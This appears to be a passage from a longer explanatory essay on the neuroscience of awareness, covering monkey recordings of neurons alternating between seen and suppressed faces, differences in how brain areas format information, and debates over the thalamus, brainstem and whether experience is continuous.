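*Your Brain May Be Switching Between Two Versions of Reality* (Starr, 2026) describes an experiment in which two macaques wore glasses with one red lens and one cyan lens, so the researchers could show each eye a different picture. In a technique called flash suppression, they showed a face to one eye and then suddenly added a second face in the other, which should have hidden the first. The monkeys couldn't report what they saw, so the researchers tested people with the same technique and confirmed that the second face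 dominated.

According to a Chinese news report, *猴子神经信号揭示：眼不见，不代表脑不知* (Hou, 2026), the researchers recorded from the monkeys' IT and PFC, first showing them each face alone to learn what pattern of activity it produced. When both faces were present, the activity switched between the two patterns up to 15 times a second. *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (The Transmitter, 2026) puts each turn at roughly 60 milliseconds, which would give each face about eight turns a second. The preprint calls these turns "conscious and suppressed micro-epochs" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Scientists Find Evidence That the Human Brain Is Constantly Snapping Between Different Realities*).

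RexMolón's *Descubren que el cerebro alterna entre imágenes visibles e invisibles* reports that the activity contained enough information to reconstruct each face with considerable accuracy. A steady blend of the two would be more likely to yield a face that looked a little like both, although random noise in such a blend might also make a decoder that has to choose between the faces jump back and forth.

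The signals for the two faces were about equally strong. Tsao told Hou that this was astonishing, because earlier experiments with monkeys had found only weak responses to pictures outside awareness. But the signal for the seen face was more precise. Neurons responded more sharply to its features during its turns than to the suppressed face's features during the other turns. So a difference in strength doesn't explain why one face reaches awareness, but a difference in precision might.

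### How averaging hid the alternation

Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos, who used flash suppression while recording from monkeys' PFC, explained to Hou why nobody had noticed the alternation in experiments like these. Older methods recorded one neuron at a time, so researchers had to average over many trials and neurons, which can erase anything that happens within a few dozen milliseconds.

For example, a neuron might fire 40 times a second during turns for face A and 10 times a second during turns for face B. If the turns start at different moments on different trials, about half the trials will be in a turn for each face at any given instant. The average across trials will then stay at (40 + 10) / 2 = 25 impulses a second, which hides the alternation. A single trial doesn't reveal it either, because in 60 milliseconds the neuron produces an average of 2.4 impulses for A and 0.6 for B, too few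 to tell which face it is representing.

Recording many neurons at once solves the problem, for the same reason that a decoder could read the mixed prefrontal cells in the earlier example. With 100 neurons like this one and 100 with the opposite preference, the two groups' totals would differ by about 180 impulses during a single turn for A, roughly ten times the random variation. Hesse, Tsao and colleagues could see the alternation because they recorded hundreds of neurons at once.

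The same neuron can also appear to follow the percept, as most IT neurons did in earlier experiments. Coding may be sharper for whichever face the monkey sees.

| | Turns for A | Turns for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey sees A | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Monkey sees B | 35 | 5 | 20 |

*Invented firing rates, in impulses a second, for a neuron that prefers face A.*

On average, this neuron fires more when the monkey sees A, but the average doesn't show that the neuron spends half its time representing the hidden face. Alternation might also explain why the activity of the whole group in Hesse and Tsao's 2020 experiment mostly fell between the pattern for a face and the pattern for an object. This would happen if each measurement covered several turns. Hesse and Tsao offered two explanations at the time, and the new result favours the one in which impulses at different times represent different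 pictures.

Rapid alternation may have no special connection with awareness. The neuroscientist John Sakon pointed out to Hou that researchers had recorded a similar alternation between two patterns of neural activity in rats while studying how the brain represents an animal's surroundings. Such alternation may be a common way for a group of neurons to deal with two incompatible interpretations.

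### Why one face and not the other?

People in flash suppression experiments report that the new face stays in view. If monkeys see what people see, their experience stays the same while activity in IT and PFC neurons alternates between the two faces several times a second. The argument depends on the display looking the same to both species, because the reports came from people and the neural recordings came from monkeys.

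If the same neurons switch between carrying the seen face and the hidden one every 60 milliseconds, several explanations of awareness based on anatomy face a problem. The neurons' connections stay the same whichever face they carry, so wide connections or recurrent loops can't be enough to make a representation conscious, although they may be necessary. A supporter of workspace theory could reply that only the seen face is broadcast along those connections. But broadcasting would then have to mean more than a strong signal in PFC, since the hidden face produced one too.

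The brain might code the seen face more precisely than the unseen one, or another part of the brain might use the activity from only one kind of turn. The researchers recorded from a few areas in two animals, so the difference could also lie in an area they didn't record, which might represent the seen face without interruption. Lucia Melloni, a neuroscientist who worked on the Cogitate experiment, praised the preprint to Hou but said it doesn't address why the brain becomes conscious of one picture and not the other.

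Hesse, Tsao and colleagues speculate that alternating between the seen face and the hidden one in IT lets the brain consider other interpretations of a scene without disturbing what the animal is doing. To test whether both representations matter for seeing, researchers could disturb IT only while it represents the seen face, or only while it represents the hidden one. They would need to detect each representation as it occurred, but they have already timed TMS to a person's momentary brain state. If the seen face looked unchanged in both cases, the neural basis for seeing it would probably be outside IT.

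### Carrying information and using it

The hidden face is an extreme example of information that an analyst can decode but the animal apparently can't see. Even when two regions carry the same information and the animal uses it, the regions may use it differently. In *Information formatting in neuronal populations predicts differential functional contributions to behavior*, Ruff, Markman and colleagues (2026) ask why the brain has distinct areas when neurons all over it seem to encode nearly everything. They propose that areas differ in how they format information.

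Researchers trained two monkeys to watch moving dots and report their direction by looking at a point on a surrounding ring. Accurate answers earned more juice, and marks on the ring showed which directions earned larger rewards. The researchers recorded simultaneously from 258 sites or neurons in MT and 322 in the dorsolateral PFC. Both areas carried information about the motion and the reward, so a decoder would have detected both in each area.

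The difference in format is easiest to see for a single neuron. Let m be how well the motion matches the neuron's preferred direction and w the size of the reward there. Its firing rate might be

r = am + bw + cmw

where a, b and c are constants. If c is zero, a bigger reward adds the same amount to the firing whatever the direction of the dots, and the two kinds of information stay separate. If c is not zero, the reward changes how strongly the neuron responds to motion. Ruff and colleagues measured something similar across whole populations. MT kept motion and reward separate, but PFC combined them in a form suited to making a decision. The difference remained after the researchers removed signals related to the monkeys' choices.

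They then built a simple network with the same two formats and used it to predict the effects of stimulating each area. If the dots moved right and the stimulated neurons preferred upward motion, for example, stimulating MT made monkeys choose a direction in between, up and to the right, while stimulating PFC made them choose either right or up. PFC stimulation also had a much larger effect when the neurons' preferred direction earned the larger reward, but reward did not detectably change the effect of MT stimulation.

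Averaging could also have hidden this. If a monkey chose right on half the PFC trials and up on the other half, its average choice would be the same diagonal as in MT.

Ruff and colleagues tested only two monkeys, and the network reproduced the pattern of the monkeys' behaviour but not the exact numbers. When the reward didn't vary, MT stimulation also occasionally produced all-or-nothing choices if the two directions were far apart, so the contrast with PFC isn't absolute. The experiment tested decisions, so nobody knows how the dots looked to the monkeys during stimulation. MT stimulation may have changed the motion they saw and PFC stimulation their choice, or both may have changed only the choice. Still, the experiment shows that two areas with much the same decodable information can affect behaviour quite differently. Decoding a face from activity in IT and PFC therefore doesn't show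 whether or how either area contributes to seeing it.

### The thalamus as a gate

All four regions in the invented table could be in the cortex. Researchers have mostly looked there for the basis of awareness, partly because of the methods they use. Stockart and colleagues note that scalp recordings and MEG are insensitive to structures below the cortex, so these structures may look less important than they are. Most researchers also classify them as enabling conditions, like the electrical supply to the television in Crick and Koch's comparison.

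In 2025, Zepeng Fang and colleagues reported recordings from the thalamus that don't fit this comparison very well. They studied five people who already had electrodes in the thalamus and PFC for an experimental treatment for severe headaches. The patients looked for a barely visible pattern and moved their eyes to report whether they had seen it. Activity related to seeing was earlier and stronger in the intralaminar and medial nuclei of the thalamus than in its ventral nuclei or in PFC. Slow rhythms in the intralaminar and medial nuclei also seemed to drive brief synchrony between the thalamus and PFC. Fang and colleagues concluded that these nuclei act as a gate for conscious perception.

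An enabling condition that stayed constant could not predict whether the patient saw the pattern, but one that fluctuates could. If the voltage in a house rises and falls, a lamp's brightness will follow it, though the voltage is only something the lamp needs. Similarly, a brief increase in alertness could determine whether the patient sees a faint pattern. Thalamic activity would then predict awareness from moment to moment, even if the thalamus were only an enabling condition.

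A more useful test is whether thalamic activity depends on what a person sees. The patients only had to detect a pattern, which doesn't test this. If the activity is the same for stripes, a face or a house, it can help explain why someone sees anything at all, but something else must determine which of these they see. The timing also doesn't show that the thalamus became active first, because Fang and colleagues compared it with PFC and not with visual cortex. And since the patients reported every answer with an eye movement, some of the activity may have resulted from deciding what to report.

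### Children born without most of the cortex

If some experience survived without any cortex, the structures below it would have to be more than a power supply. In hydranencephaly, a rare disorder, a child is born with fluid in place of most of the cerebral hemispheres but with the brainstem largely intact. Doctors often classify these children as being in an unconscious vegetative state, according to Cottier (2026), in *Have we been looking for consciousness in the wrong place?*

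Bjorn Merker argued in a 2007 review that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness, to which the cortex adds much of the content. He had spent time with several children born with most of their cortex missing, and with their families. He described children who were awake and alert, smiled and laughed, fussed when unhappy, and responded differently to familiar people.

The children can't say what they feel, so it is hard to show that they have experiences. People with blindsight respond to things they say they can't see, so turning towards a sound or a face doesn't prove awareness of it. But refusing to count any behaviour as evidence would also rule out awareness in monkeys and babies, which few researchers would accept. Laughter and distress that fit the situation are better evidence than a simple reflex.

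Many of the children also have some cortex left, and some of it may work. A brain that has developed without most of its cortex may be organised differently from one that loses it later. So even if Merker is right about these children, an adult's brainstem might not be able to support experience alone. His cases also don't weaken the evidence that colour vision depends on cortex near V4, because a child could feel pleasure without a cortex and still be unable to see colour.

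### The argument from pain

In 2026 Marshall Devor and a co-author proposed in *The Neuroscientist* that a structure in the brainstem produces "raw sentience" and also controls what receives attention. Raw sentience is the bare feeling of being someone who is aware, which they say would remain if a person closed their eyes and blocked their ears. They distinguish it from the particular things a person is aware of, such as sights and sounds. *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness* (Dolan, 2026) summarises their argument.

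One argument against the cortex producing the experience of pain is that stimulating it almost never hurts, even though current in visual cortex can make people see light and current in auditory cortex can make them hear sounds. If the cortex produced pain, one would expect a current somewhere in it to cause pain fairly often. Two other findings support this argument. A patient described in 2015 had extensive damage to the areas usually associated with pain but could still feel it fully. In 2001, Devor and a colleague put tiny doses of an anaesthetic into one small part of the brainstem in rats, and the animals went into a state like general anaesthesia.

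The rarity of pain during cortical stimulation is weaker evidence than it seems. In 2012, Laure Mazzola and colleagues reviewed thousands of cortical stimulations in people with epilepsy and found that just over 1 per cent caused pain. Nearly all the sites where stimulation caused pain were in or beside the rear of the insula. If only a small patch of cortex is involved in pain, stimulation across the whole cortex will rarely cause it. And if pain depends on thoroughly mixed cells, a current might fail to evoke it for the same reason that stimulating PFC may fail to change what someone sees.

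The 2015 patient still had most of his cortex, so his case suggests only that certain cortical areas are unnecessary for pain. In the rats, an anaesthetic in the brainstem should have the same effect whether the brainstem produces experience or merely keeps the rest of the brain awake. Cottier reports that virtually all neuroscientists agree that consciousness in a healthy human brain depends on continuous exchange between the cortex and the structures beneath it. They disagree about whether those structures could support any experience alone, and disabling one of them can't answer that.

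For a specific experience, we can at least try to distinguish the activity that makes it up from the activity that only enables it. The activity that makes up the sight of a face should be different when the person sees a house. We can't make this comparison for raw sentience, because it has no content that can be changed while everything else stays the same. Devor and his co-author may be right that theories based on the cortex leave something out, but their proposal answers a different question from the one binocular rivalry experiments were designed to address. Evidence for it would not show that awareness of a face arises in the brainstem.

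### Does experience form a continuous stream?

Nearly all experiments on awareness also rely on the assumption that an awake person is conscious of something at every moment, and that a neural correlate should therefore be present for as long as the experience lasts. Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts question this in *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026). They think the main obstacle to progress may be the intuition that waking life consists of a stream of conscious representations. Other researchers have blamed the field's slow progress on shifting definitions, imprecise measurements or the private nature of experience. Fallon and Pitts suggest that experience may be composed with uneven rhythms, in "ragtime", even though life happens in real time.

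EPFL's *How the brain produces consciousness in “time slices”* describes an older version of the idea that experience comes in separate pieces. In this model, the brain processes information unconsciously, and consciousness arises only in intervals of up to 400 milliseconds, with none in between. Some illusions make this seem less strange. If two discs of different colours flash one after the other in different places, people may see a single disc that moves and changes colour on the way. They can't have known the second colour before the second disc appeared, so the brain must have put the experience together afterwards. Perception of timing is also limited. According to *Is Consciousness a “Stream”?*, two lights that flash less than about 100 milliseconds apart look simultaneous.

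The Cogitate researchers assumed that participants were conscious of a picture for as long as it was on the screen, so activity that faded early counted against a theory unless the theory allowed for silent storage. If people are conscious of an unchanging picture only now and then, the fading is much weaker evidence against such a theory. "Sustained firing" in the invented table would have the same problem, because nobody could say how long a correlate should last without knowing how long the experience lasts.

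The monkeys' alternating neurons are compatible with this view. The representation of the seen face had gaps of about 60 milliseconds, and two flashes that close together look simultaneous. A viewer might therefore not notice the gaps, and a face could seem steadily in view even though no neurons in IT represented it steadily. It is just as possible that experience really is continuous and that another part of the brain or a slower process fills the gaps.

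Dropping the assumption makes it hard to disprove the claim that a region produces awareness. If the region stops responding while someone looks at a face, a supporter of the claim could always say that the person wasn't conscious of the face at that moment. To prevent this, a theory would have to predict when experiences occur, and researchers would need a way to check. People's reports are little help because they come later, and people are bad at timing their own experiences to within a tenth of a second.
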